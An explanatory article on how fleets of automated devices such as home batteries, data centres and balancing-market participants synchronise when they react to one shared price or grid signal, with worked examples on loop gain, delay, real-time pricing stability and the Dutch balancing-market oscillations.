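# Synchronization and herding when many automated agents react to one shared signal

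## How one shared signal joins separate machines into a feedback loop

Many automated devices act on information that reaches them all at about the same time. For example, trading programs follow one share price, and home batteries and car chargers follow one electricity price. Such a price, measurement, forecast or command is a *shared signal*, and the rule a device uses to turn it into an action is its *response rule*. Devices with similar response rules tend to act at the same moment, which is called *synchronization*. Their combined action can be large enough to move the price or measurement they were responding to, which creates a feedback loop. Some of these loops settle by themselves, some swing back and forth, and some run to an extreme within minutes, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 on the US stock market.

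### One round of the loop

A small island grid might have 10,000 home batteries. Each stores 8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and charges at 4 kilowatts (kW), the base case for Germany in Hirth (2026), *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*. When all of them charge at once, they draw 40 megawatts (MW). The grid operator publishes a new price every five minutes. The batteries exchange no messages, but they all follow the same rule, charging when the price is below 50 euros per megawatt-hour and stopping otherwise.

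One windy noon, the island's generators produce 25 MW more than its consumers use, and the shared price signal drops to 40 euros. This is below the 50-euro threshold, so ten thousand controllers start charging their batteries, which adds 40 MW of demand. The 25 MW surplus becomes a 15 MW shortage, the next price rises to perhaps 60 euros, and all the batteries stop charging. The surplus then returns, and the price falls back to 40 euros. If nothing else on the island reacts, the fleet keeps switching every five minutes until the wind drops or the batteries are full. An empty battery of this size needs 2.2 hours of charging, and the batteries charge only half the time, so the switching could last almost four and a half hours.

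Fleets of this size and larger already exist. *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) reported on one in December. In California, more than 100,000 households sent 535 MW to the grid, about 5 kW each, in a two-hour test on 29 July 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet*. The test began at exactly 7 pm, according to *Power to the People*, by the utility PG&E. By 6 October 2026 the record was 745 MW, according to *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026). Unlike the island's operator, the companies running these batteries control them centrally, but a price threshold can still trigger them. One Californian scheme starts automatically once the wholesale price for the next day passes 200 dollars per megawatt-hour, according to *Tesla and Sunrun's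 virtual power plant dispatch record 580 MW to California grid* (2026), from the news digest Goodlede.

On an electricity grid, the machines' joint action produces a new signal by changing the balance between generation and consumption. The two have to match at every moment, and the frequency of the alternating current, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, shows any mismatch. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Britain's grid operator tries to stay within 0.2 Hz of the target, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*, by holding reserves of plants and batteries that can change their output at short notice. In continental Europe, the first reserves respond to a deviation of just 0.02 Hz and deliver within 30 seconds. Automatic reserves take over from them within five minutes, and manually activated ones follow after 15 minutes, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's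 *System frequency*. Past a deviation of 0.2 Hz, protective equipment begins to disconnect plants and parts of the network.

On the island, a fleet that responds to a five-minute price acts just as the automatic reserves are taking effect, so the two corrections can add together.

### Gain, overshoot and delay

*Loop gain* is the size of a deviation after one trip round the loop divided by its size before. On the island, a surplus of 25 MW became a shortage of 15 MW, a loop gain of 0.6. On the next trip, that shortage became a surplus of 25 MW, a gain of about 1.7. The two gains multiply to one, so the swings neither die out nor grow.

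Under the threshold rule, the fleet always adds or removes 40 MW, however large the deviation is. It would correct a surplus of 40 MW exactly, but it would turn a surplus of 5 MW into a shortage of 35 MW, a gain of seven. The rule therefore amplifies the smallest deviations most.

*Overshoot* is a joint response larger than the deviation it was meant to correct, so that a deviation in the opposite direction appears: 40 MW against 25 MW in the example, 15 MW too much. Overshoot need not make a loop unstable. Suppose that the batteries can vary their power, and that in each round the fleet changes its total by *k* times the deviation in the latest report. What remains is

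$$d_{n+1} = (1-k)\,d_n$$

where $d_n$ is the deviation in round *n*. With *k* = 1.5, a shortage of 100 MW becomes a surplus of 50 MW, then a shortage of 25 MW, and so on towards zero. The fleet overshoots every time, but the loop gain is 0.5 and the swings fade. With *k* = 2.5 the gain is 1.5, and the same shortage grows into a surplus of 150 MW and then a shortage of 225 MW.

*Delay* is the time between a change in the system and the agents' response to the signal that reports it, five minutes on the island. Its effect is easiest to see if the adjustable fleet receives each report one round late:

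$$d_{n+1} = d_n - k\,d_{n-1}$$

The table follows a shortage of 100 MW that appears in round 0. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Round | Full correction (*k* = 1), no delay | Full correction (*k* = 1), one round late | Quarter correction (*k* = 0.25), one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 | 31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
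| 6 | 0 | 100 | 11 |

With the delay, the rule that was perfect without it makes the fleet swing back and forth forever, because in round 3 the fleet is still correcting a shortage it removed in round 2. If the fleet makes only a quarter of the correction, part of the shortage lasts longer, but the swings die out.

The same thing happens to a car dealer in Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2008), an introduction to feedback for general readers. The dealer wants to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. She averages sales over five days before she reacts, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. When demand rises by 10 percent and stays there, her stock falls while the new cars are on their way, so she orders still more. Then all the cars arrive, and the stock swings up and down around its new target. She first tries to react faster. Averaging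 over two days makes the swings slightly worse, if anything, and making up shortfalls in two days instead of three makes them much worse. Stretching the correction to six days reduces them. The factory's delivery time is the most important delay, and she cannot change it. If she reacts faster, she only places more orders before the first ones arrive.

Faster software shortens the part of the delay inside the machine. If the rest comes from the interval between price updates or the time a power plant takes to start, faster software can raise the loop's gain and leave most of the delay unchanged.

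### Why independent machines behave like one large machine

Without the shared price, if each of the 10,000 batteries needed one full charge a day and began at a random time, about 920 would be charging at any moment, drawing 3.7 MW in total. The count would rarely differ from 920 by more than about 60, because early and late starts cancel out. This spread of consumption over time is called *load diversity*, and it keeps the combined peak of many devices far below the sum of their individual peaks.

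With the shared price, either all 10,000 batteries draw power or none do, even though they have separate owners and never communicate. Machines that apply the same rule to the same input have no differences to cancel out, so they affect the grid like a single 40 MW device that is either on or off. If owners chose different thresholds, for instance spread between 40 and 60 euros, that would restore some of the diversity even with one price for everybody.

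Households with many other appliances lie between these extremes. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households. The ratio of their joint peak to the sum of their separate peaks was 0.30 without price-driven cars and 0.66 when half of the households had a car that timed its charging by a fixed hourly price.

Whether this counts as herding depends on the definition. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) use the word only for investors who change a decision after observing what others did. In their example, 20 of 100 investors think well of an investment and 80 do not. If a few of the 20 happen to decide first, some of the 80 may take those purchases as evidence and follow, and eventually most of the 100 may buy something that a majority had privately judged a bad idea. This kind of herding requires investors to decide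 in sequence and see earlier decisions, and a little new information can break it.

Bikhchandani and Sharma use "spurious herding" for cases where many investors make the same trade without copying one another, such as selling shares because interest rates have risen. The batteries and British television viewers also fit this description. When England missed a penalty and lost the 1990 World Cup semi-final, electricity demand jumped by 2,800 MW, about as much as a million kettles use, and NESO (2026) still lists this as the record. Research on electric cars uses "herding" for any crowding into the same choice, and this broader sense is the practical one for machines. The cause still matters for the remedy. Hiding other investors' trades could stop a cascade of imitation, but hiding the batteries from one another would achieve nothing because they are not imitating one another.

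The two are hard to separate in data because clustered trades may come from imitation or from a common reaction to a public announcement. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), much of the empirical literature had simply counted the clusters as herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma also call the spurious kind efficient, because each investor responds sensibly to a real change. That is fair for a rise in interest rates, but not for the island, where every battery responds sensibly to a price that stops being accurate as soon as they have all responded.

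### Fixed prices, responsive prices and anticipation

The football match had no feedback because the viewers' kettles did not affect the result. A *fixed price*, which the literature calls exogenous or open-loop, also has no feedback. It is a price path set in advance that does not change when agents respond to it, such as a cheap night tariff. Every battery then faces the same problem with the same numbers, so in Hirth's model they all charge at full power in the same cheapest 2.2 hours. Because the price does not respond to this charging, nothing dampens it or makes it oscillate.

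A *responsive price* changes with the load it attracts (the literature calls it endogenous or closed-loop). Whether a price is responsive depends partly on the size of the fleet. The island's 10,000 batteries move the island's price, but in Germany even a market price would be effectively fixed for a fleet that small. Its 40 MW is about a quarter of one percent of the 17,000 MW that national demand, net of wind and solar power, falls to on the winter night Hirth examines most closely.

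Once a fleet is large enough, charging in the cheapest hour makes that hour more expensive, and some batteries can charge for less in the next hour. Hirth considers the end point of this process, where no battery can gain by switching hours and the price is the same in every hour the fleet charges. In the German case, charging then spreads over the equivalent of 4.5 hours at an even rate, about twice the 2.2 hours under a fixed price.

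This end point depends on somebody taking the response into account before it happens. In a day-ahead auction, retailers can submit bids that state how much they would buy at each price, and the auction sets the price and quantity together before any battery switches on. On the island, such an auction would sell the batteries only the 25 MW available, or 2.5 kW each. The price alone would not produce this split, because at the price where the market balances, every battery is indifferent between charging and waiting. Something else has to divide up the 25 MW, and Hirth assumes that each battery gets a share in proportion to its storage.

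The island's five-minute price also responds to the fleet's charging, but only after the fact, so the batteries overshoot and their charging swings between 40 MW and zero. When the feedback is anticipated, the same batteries spread out their charging for the same surplus.

It is less certain how well real markets anticipate customers' joint response. Hirth's simulation of electric cars assumes that retailers predict it correctly, but Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not allow for it when they buy power. Where they don't, *real-time pricing*, which charges consumers a price that follows the wholesale market hour by hour or faster, comes closer to the island's case. MIT IDSS's *Power Grids and Real-Time Pricing* summarises research at MIT which found that such pricing can make prices more volatile as consumers become more price-sensitive relative to producers.

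## When real-time electricity prices become unstable

The MIT research on volatile prices, *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012), is a mathematical model. Its consumers respond more gradually than the island's batteries. They use a little less when the price rises a little, and nobody has to switch everything on or off at once. The price can still swing further and further from the level that would balance the market if consumers respond to it more strongly than generators do.

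### From one price to the next

The model has generators, consumers and a grid operator that must match the two. Consumers do not tell the operator how much they would use at each price, so the operator has to guess. In every interval, the same steps follow one another:

1. The operator forecasts consumption. In the simplest version, it assumes that consumers will use as much as in the last interval (a *persistence forecast*).
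2. It finds the cheapest way to generate that amount and sets the price at the marginal cost, which is the cost of the last megawatt-hour.
3. Consumers see the price and use electricity until one more megawatt-hour would cost more than it is worth to them. Reserves cover any difference from the forecast.
4. The amount they actually used becomes the next forecast.

If $S(p)$ is the amount generators supply at price $p$ and $D(p)$ is the amount consumers use, the four steps reduce to one line:

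$$S(p_{t+1}) = D(p_t)$$

The operator sets each new price to match supply with the demand that the old price produced. A high price lowers consumption, so the operator forecasts low consumption and sets a low price, which raises consumption again. Economists call this cycle a cobweb and know it from markets where producers must decide how much to make before they learn the price.

These steps were close to practice. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter's 2011 draft of the same paper describes some of grid operators' popular forecasting methods as variations on persistence, and notes that most US regions ran their real-time markets in five-minute intervals. The draft also covers the opposite arrangement, where consumers learn the price only after they have used the electricity, so they have to guess it. If they guess that the last price will repeat, the price follows the same path. The only difference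 is that the consumers, not the operator, pay for wrong guesses.

### A price 10 euros too high

Suppose a market balances at 50 euros per megawatt-hour and 1,000 MW. For every euro the price rises, generators supply 10 MW more and consumers use 8 MW less. If something pushes the price to 60 euros, consumers use 920 MW. The operator then forecasts 920 MW, which generators supply at 42 euros. At that price consumers use 1,064 MW, so the next price is 56.40 euros. The deviation from 50 euros goes from 10 to −8 to 6.4. Each deviation is 0.8 times the size of the previous one, so the loop gain is 0.8.

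If consumers use 12 MW less for each euro, the gain is 1.2, and the deviation goes from 10 to −12 to 14.4.

| Interval | Price with gain 0.8 (euros) | Price with gain 1.2 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 44.9 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 70.7 |
| 5 | 46.7 | 25.1 |
| 6 | 52.6 | 79.9 |

After an hour of five-minute intervals, the first price is within 1 euro of 50 euros, and the second is 89 euros away from 50 euros. Shorter intervals would make the swings grow sooner in this model, because the gain per interval would stay the same.

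### The elasticity condition

In the example, the loop gain is the consumers' response per euro divided by the generators'. Real supply and demand curves bend, so Roozbehani and colleagues work with elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by one percent, and the price elasticity of supply is the corresponding change in generation. At 50 euros, a one percent rise is half a euro, so the first group of consumers cuts its use by 4 MW, or 0.4 percent, and generators add 5 MW, or 0.5 percent. The *relative price elasticity* is the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply, ignoring the minus sign, which is 0.8 here.

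This ratio can differ from one price to another. Roozbehani and colleagues take its largest value over all prices and prove that the market is stable if

$$\theta^* = \max_p \left| \frac{\varepsilon_D(p)}{\varepsilon_S(p)} \right| < 1$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_S$ are the elasticities of demand and supply. Stable means that the price settles at its balancing level from any starting point.

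The proof follows the gap between the generation that the operator scheduled and the electricity that consumers used. The next schedule equals the last consumption, so the new price changes the schedule by exactly the old gap. The new price also changes consumption, and this change is the new gap. If consumers respond less than generators to every price change, each gap is smaller than the one before it. (With elasticities the gaps are in percentage terms, but the argument is the same.)

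The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The 2011 draft described the market as becoming unstable once the maximal ratio exceeds one, but in the 2012 version, a ratio above one means only that the theory no longer gives a useful limit on volatility. The paper shows why the weaker wording is right with an example that has a simple supply curve and consumers who need a minimum amount of electricity whatever the price. The maximal ratio is two, but the price still settles when that minimum is 0.3 or 0.5 units. Roozbehani and colleagues prove this with a more general definition of elasticity.

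This is because the ratio comes close to two only at prices near zero. At the price where the market balances, the ratio is about 0.86 for the smaller minimum and 0.46 for the larger one. It is exactly one when the minimum is 0.25, and with a lower minimum the simulated price no longer settles. So the ratio at the balancing price determines whether small swings die out, while the maximal ratio is a stricter test that also covers large swings.

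A stable market can still be volatile. Consumption constantly changes for reasons unrelated to the price, and the loop carries each disturbance into later intervals. The theory's upper limit on volatility is proportional to $1/(1-\theta^*)$. Compared with a market without price response, the limit is 2 times as high when the ratio $\theta^*$ is 0.5, 5 times as high at 0.8 and 20 times as high at 0.95.

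### Why batteries raise the gain

Batteries and automated appliances make consumers respond more strongly to the price but don't change the generators' response. In the example, 20,000 home batteries of the island's type are enough to raise the gain from 0.8 to 1.2. If their owners choose thresholds spread evenly between 40 and 60 euros, the fleet's charging falls from 80 MW to zero as the price rises through that range, which adds 4 MW per euro to the consumers' response.

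Outside that range no more batteries switch, so the swings stop growing. As long as the batteries have room, the price ends up jumping between 30 and 70 euros every interval, a permanent swing like the island's. If the owners spread their thresholds from 20 to 80 euros, the gain would be 0.93 and the swings would fade.

Consumers who do not respond to the price help stabilize the market because they dilute the response of those who do. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small share of consumers on real-time pricing would not make the market much more volatile, though a large share might.

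Many market participants have no reason to help stabilize prices. A household whose devices can change their consumption at no cost loses little when prices are volatile, and storage owners profit from volatility by buying at low prices and selling at high ones. The volatility does harm the grid operator and generators that cannot change their output quickly.

### What the simulations show

Roozbehani and colleagues simulated a market over 24 hours with a new price every five minutes. Without real-time pricing, demand ranged from about 2 to 6 gigawatts (GW) and averaged 4 GW. They then replaced part of this demand with price-responsive demand, kept average demand the same, and compared how much the market changed from one interval to the next.

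In the first run, only 7.5 percent of the original demand remained unresponsive. Prices became 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing, and the paper calls this market practically unstable. In the second run, 70 percent remained unresponsive, and demand became 2.33 times as volatile. The supply and demand curves differ between the runs, but in both the responsive consumers have twice the elasticity of the generators, so most of the difference comes from the share of demand that responds. Across all consumers, the ratio of consumer to generator elasticity is around 1.85 in the first market and 0.6 in the second. The second market is stable by the theorem's definition, even though real-time pricing more than doubled the volatility of its demand.

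A third set of runs varied the share of unresponsive consumers in steps of five percentage points, with 50 random repetitions at each step. Volatility rose steadily as more consumers became responsive.

These results depend on very responsive consumers. The simulated demand curves have elasticities between −1 and −2, while *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues, 2013) puts the usual range between 0 and −1. The simulations show how instability can arise, but they are a poor guide to its size. Roozbehani and colleagues asked for tests with actual market data, and the oscillations in the Dutch and Belgian balancing markets have since provided some.

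### A supply curve from New South Wales

Tan and colleagues mainly study hackers who tamper with price signals, but they first analyse the price loop without any attack. They used half-hourly data from New South Wales, Australia, for January 2012 to fit a straight supply line, in which supply is 4,503 MW plus 152 MW for every dollar per megawatt-hour. They modelled demand as a fixed part plus a part with constant elasticity.

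With this combination, setting the price from the last interval's demand does not guarantee stability. In one run, the fixed demand was 2,000 MW, the elasticity was −0.6 and the balancing price was 20 dollars. The price started at 21 dollars and oscillated instead of returning to 20. This fits the simple rule, since at 20 dollars those consumers respond by about 166 MW per dollar and the generators by 152, a gain of 1.09. In another setting, with 4,000 MW of fixed demand and an elasticity of −0.8, the price could diverge whenever the balancing price was below 20 dollars, as about a fifth of the prices in the data were. Low prices are riskier here because a one percent change in a low price is only a few cents, which hardly changes what generators supply.

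The supply line comes from a real market, but the consumers' response is still an assumption, and again a fairly strong one.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues also propose that the operator should correct the price in proportion to the last mismatch between supply and demand, taking both sides' responses into account. In the euro example with a gain of 1.2, generators would supply 1,100 MW at 60 euros and consumers would use 880 MW, a mismatch of 220 MW. With the persistence forecast, the operator cuts the price by 22 euros, which would close the gap if only generators responded. But consumers respond too, so each euro of the cut closes the gap by 22 MW. A cut of 10 euros is therefore enough, and the larger cut makes the price overshoot.

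The full rule is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \frac{2\eta}{a+b}\,\big(S(p_t) - D(p_t)\big)$$

where *a* and *b* are the consumers' and generators' responses in megawatts per euro and *η* is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. At *η* = 0.5 the price makes exactly the right move. Smaller values bring it back slowly, and larger ones make it overshoot a little but still settle. The operator has to know *a*, which it can only estimate from past prices and consumption. At *η* = 0.5 this estimate can be wrong by up to 50 percent before the guarantee of stability fails.

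A better forecast based only on past consumption helps less. If the operator in the euro example forecast consumption as the average of the last two intervals, the swings with a gain of 1.2 would fade. Roozbehani and colleagues tested such forecasts, which combine several past values, in markets with curved supply and demand. The forecasts could calm small swings up to a maximal ratio of about three. But once the ratio was above 1.05, no such forecast brought the price back to equilibrium from every starting point.

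### Consumers who remember

The consumers described so far respond only to the current price. But a household that delays its laundry or car charging when the price is high still has to do it later, so its next decision depends on what it has put off. Roozbehani and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. They expect the effect to be even stronger when devices follow price thresholds, because a modest price can release a large backlog of demand after an expensive period but almost none after a cheap one.

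*Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models and Real-Time Pricing* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) models the feedback loop between price and demand with consumers who know how much electricity they need in each period and can postpone some of it. Postponing causes them discomfort that grows with the square of the backlog. They also expect the next price to be the same as the current one. Under these assumptions, their best decision is to postpone consumption when the price has risen and catch up when it has fallen.

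With generation costs that also grow with the square of output, the price follows

$$p_t = -\varepsilon\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,p_{t-2} + 2\alpha d$$

where *d* is the electricity consumers need, *α* sets the cost of generation, and *ε* is *α* divided by the corresponding number for the discomfort of a backlog. The price settles if and only if *ε* is below one half. In the paper's simulations, it settles at 0.48 and diverges at 0.51.

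The limit is one half instead of one because these consumers respond to changes in the price. When the price alternates between 10 euros too high and 10 euros too low, it changes by 20 euros each time, so the response is twice as large as it would be if they responded to the 10-euro deviation.

Zhou and colleagues then added a second kind of consumer discomfort, from using more or less electricity than needed at the moment. Each decision now also depends on the previous period's consumption, and the stable range grows. With a ratio of 0.51, a very small penalty for this discomfort stopped the divergence, and a larger one also made the price settle faster.

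In the same model, postponing can also flatten slow, predictable price cycles. When the need for electricity rose and fell in a 12-hour cycle, consumers with a ratio of 0.48 reduced the price cycle to about 84 percent of what it would otherwise have been, even though they were close to the point where fast swings no longer die out.

The model treats all consumers as one average consumer, so it assumes synchronization and cannot show how it arises. It also leaves out the limits of the network. How consumers respond also depends heavily on what they expect. *Reliable Power Grid* (2021), an essay on alternatives to surge pricing, gives the example of ride-hailing drivers who hear of a high price in another part of town but may stay where they are because they expect it to be over by the time they arrive. Consumers who think the same way would respond too little, whereas Zhou's consumers respond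 as if the current price would last.

### Whether demand bids in the market

Economists argue that real-time pricing cuts peak demand and flattens consumption. Roozbehani and colleagues cite work by Severin Borenstein and others, who concluded that it does this better than other time-varying tariffs. The MIT model doesn't contradict them, but it assumes that nobody tells the operator in advance how consumers will respond.

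That assumption matters if 220 MW of wind power suddenly drops out of the euro market with a gain of 1.2. If consumers did not respond at all, the price would have to rise from 50 to 72 euros for other generators to replace the loss. If the operator knows how consumers respond, it can immediately set the price at 60 euros, at which generators add 100 MW and consumers cut their use by 120 MW. If the operator uses a persistence forecast, it first sets the price at 72 euros. Consumers then cut their use by 264 MW, which is more than the loss, and the next prices are 45.60, 77.30 and 39.30 euros. A stronger consumer response reduces the price rise when the operator knows how consumers will respond, but makes the swings larger when it doesn't.

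The obvious way to inform the operator is to let buyers bid, as retailers can in a day-ahead auction. O'Neill, Lew and Ela (2023) argue for a market in which large customers and retailers bid. The operator would then no longer need the forecast from past consumption. Such bids are still unusual. According to O'Neill and colleagues, most demand enters the schedule as a forecast quantity, and much of the small part that helps the grid is offered as extra supply.

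In *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), Hirth gives reasons to expect retailers to account for their customers' batteries when they bid. A retailer that ignores them buys too little electricity for the cheap hours and must pay the last-minute balancing price for the shortfall. If retailers are slow to learn, trading companies can notice the pattern, buy electricity for those hours in advance and earn the difference.

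This works when each battery has one best choice at the given price, for example because the batteries differ or because the fleet is small. For a large fleet of identical batteries, equally priced hours are equally good, as on the island. Hirth explains that if one hour is slightly cheaper, all the batteries move to it. The retailer expects this the next time and buys more for that hour, which makes it the most expensive one, so the fleet moves away again. This is the same cobweb pattern, with a day between rounds instead of five minutes. A contract that lets the retailer control the batteries directly avoids the problem, because the retailer can carry out exactly the plan it bid.

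Bids would not remove all volatility either. Stored energy and postponed consumption would still link one interval to the next, since a consumer with a large backlog would submit a different bid. Roozbehani and colleagues also cite a model by Cho and Meyn in which the operator knows everything and supply matches demand without delay. Prices in that model are still volatile because power plants can change their output only so fast. This volatility is different from swings that grow because of a late forecast, since it comes from a real limit of the plants.

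### Data centres that follow the price

Data centres could become some of the largest price-responsive consumers, because they can postpone computing jobs or move them to another site. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, simulated 11 sites in Texas with the capacity projected for 2030. When the sites followed a fixed price path, their combined peak demand rose from about 7.2 to 9.2 GW (28.6 percent) in a summer week and by 30 percent in a winter week. The largest change at a single site within an hour grew from 0.19 to 1.6 GW.

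The same team then let prices respond in a model of the continental US grid with 48 sites. They alternated between scheduling the data centres and updating the prices. Price differences between sites were 5.3 percent smaller than with data centres that ignored the price. At one location in Texas, the price during an early period of nearly free electricity rose to about 10 dollars per megawatt-hour. A battery there would earn a third less in the week, because its income comes from the price difference between cheap and expensive hours. In a rough projection, the time to recover its cost rose from 12 to 17 years, longer than its assumed life of 15.

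These prices show where the loop would end up if everyone could revise their plans before acting. The calculation repeats the whole week until plans and prices fit together better, but a real operator has to set the next price before seeing the response, so the calculation cannot show whether prices would settle in practice. Pan and colleagues also let sites move jobs and change their power at no cost, so they describe the response as an upper bound. Still, their sites can raise or lower their power by more than a gigawatt within an hour. An operator that learned of such a change only from the last interval's consumption would be in the same position as the operator in the MIT model.

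Australia is trying to bring consumers like these into the market in advance. In December 2024 the AEMC, the commission that makes the rules of the country's main electricity market, made a rule called *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024). It created a "dispatch mode" that lets companies pool home batteries and other small devices and have the market operator, AEMO, schedule them like power plants. Most of the rule takes effect on 23 May 2027, according to AEMO's *Integrating price-responsive resources into the National Electricity Market* (2025). Taking part is voluntary, and AEMO expects in *Price Responsive Reporting* that many devices will stay out because they cannot join or their owners choose not to. As the number of these devices grows, AEMO will find it harder to forecast demand.

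## Oscillations in the Dutch and Belgian balancing markets

The Netherlands relies on companies to react to the grid's needs without bidding first, whereas Australia wants owners of flexible devices to bid before they act. The Dutch national grid operator, TenneT, publishes within minutes how much correction the grid needs, and companies earn money by reacting to this signal. By 2024, so many fast machines were reacting that the country sometimes swung from a large surplus of electricity to a large shortage and back within minutes.

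### How a company earns money from an imbalance

Companies in the Dutch electricity market commit to production and consumption schedules. TenneT activates reserves to correct their combined deviation from these schedules, then settles the cost with them for every quarter-hour. Lips and Lens (2025) set out the payment rules in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*. When the country is short of electricity, a company that is short pays the imbalance price, and a company with a surplus receives it. The Dutch imbalance price is the price of the most expensive reserve power TenneT needed in that quarter-hour. At 200 euros per MWh, a battery that supplies 2 MWh more than scheduled earns 400 euros.

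Companies therefore have a reason to deliberately depart from their schedules when this helps the grid. This is *passive balancing*, also known as smart or implicit balancing. To show companies when deviating helps, TenneT publishes the price and the *balance delta*, the reserve power it is activating. The figures are one-minute snapshots, and TenneT's *Balance delta* describes a delay of a few minutes as unavoidable.

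According to Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, passive balancing corrects so much of the imbalance that TenneT has to activate far less reserve energy. This leaves flexible plants free for other jobs, such as relieving overloaded power lines. Passive balancing is also easier to join than the official reserves. Other countries are interested in it as well. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026), from Sweden, lists more flexibility and lower costs as expected benefits and overreaction as one of the risks.

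### Four sites that switched together

In March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland asked the Dutch regulator, ACM, to limit how fast machines may react to the balance delta. Its proposal contains the best public evidence of the problem. One chart shows the national imbalance swinging with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 in the morning. Power readings from four large sites show them switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The sites switched at the same times, which makes weather an unlikely cause.

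The proposal also compares the imbalance in each minute with the average for its quarter-hour. The typical difference was about 40 MW in November and December 2023 and about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of this increase could be seasonal, since solar output is much higher in summer.

On extreme days, TenneT had to reverse its reserves during 75 percent of quarter-hours, which is another sign of oscillation. When a reversal happens within a quarter-hour, the Dutch rules use two prices instead of one, and departures from the schedule cost money in both directions.

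The swings occurred mostly when the price for reducing generation was low. The trade associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, whose members include companies that react to the signal, largely accepted TenneT's explanation. They agreed in a written response that many renewable plants and batteries had recently joined passive balancing and that their very fast reactions had caused oscillations. But they pointed out that nobody knew exactly which companies were responsible, and that the origin of many of the swings was unclear. The four sites show that synchronized switching happened, but not how much of the swings it explains.

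TenneT's reserves could not keep up with the companies because they are only required to change their output by 20 percent of capacity per minute. They were often still correcting a surplus after the companies had turned it into a shortage. Stability in the MIT model depends on how strongly consumers and generators respond to the price, while in the Dutch market it also depends on how fast they respond.

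The Netherlands shares one grid frequency with most of the continent, and other European operators complained to TenneT about the effect of the swings. In November 2024, as Lips and Lens report, TenneT itself described them as a risk to the stability of the whole continental system. The frequency nevertheless stayed within its yearly limit in 2024 and 2025. It may be more than 0.05 Hz away from 50 Hz for up to 15,000 minutes a year. The total for 2025 was 13,922 minutes, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The total was just below the limit in 2024 and slightly above it in 2023.

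### Publishing the signal later

On 3 December 2024, TenneT increased the delay of the balance delta from two minutes to five. It meant this as a temporary measure that would make companies less certain of the result of reacting, so that they would react less. But a delay also makes a feedback loop harder to stabilize. A simple rule shows how the two effects compete:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

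Here $x_t$ is the imbalance in minute *t*, *d* is the age of the latest report in minutes, and *k* is the share of the reported imbalance that companies correct each minute. The swings fade only if *k* stays below $2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$.

| Age of the report (minutes) | Swings fade if *k* is below | Length of one full swing at the limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
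| 5 | 0.28 | 22 |

The fleet in the first section that made a full correction one round late swung forever because it was exactly at the limit for a delay of one round. With longer delays, companies at the limit are reacting to a report that is almost a quarter of a swing old. They therefore make their largest correction as the imbalance passes through zero, which pushes it out on the other side.

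By this rule, lengthening the delay from two minutes to five lowers the limit from 0.62 to 0.28. If companies kept correcting 40 percent of the reported imbalance per minute, swings that used to fade would start to grow. The longer delay helps only if companies react sufficiently less because of it. In a market that was right at the old limit, their response would have to fall by more than half.

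The rule doesn't apply well to machines that can only be on or off, like the island's batteries. Suppose the grid has a surplus of 500 MW, and 1,000 MW of flexible consumption switches on when the latest report shows a surplus and off when it shows a shortage. The grid then jumps between a surplus of 500 MW and a shortage of 500 MW. There is no *k* to reduce, and the delay affects only how long each surplus or shortage lasts.

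If the machines switch every two minutes, the average imbalance over a quarter-hour stays within 33 MW of zero because the surpluses and shortages almost cancel out, but it can reach 167 MW if they switch every five minutes. Slower switching gives the reserves more time to follow, but as on the island, the automatic reserves could be fully activated just as the machines reverse.

A real market lies between the two models. Companies have different price thresholds, so their combined response is more gradual than a single switch, and some may stop reacting when the signal gets too old. Neither model is therefore enough to determine whether the longer delay would help. According to meeting minutes that Netbeheer Nederland attached to its proposal, TenneT said in February 2025 that the situation had improved a little but that the swings were still larger than it could manage well.

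In the same meeting, Energie-Nederland asked whether companies would hold back by themselves and avoid the overshoot if TenneT instead published the balance in real time. TenneT agreed that they would, but still refused because companies that can see the balance live could also push it in the wrong direction when that is profitable.

### A speed limit for reactions

The proposed rule would have limited the *ramp rate*, the speed at which a unit changes its power. Units of up to 500 MW that react to the balance delta could have changed their power by at most 20 percent of their capacity per minute, and larger units by at most 100 MW per minute. A unit that could not limit its ramp rate would not have been allowed to react. TenneT chose 20 percent because this is the minimum ramp rate it requires of its automatic reserves.

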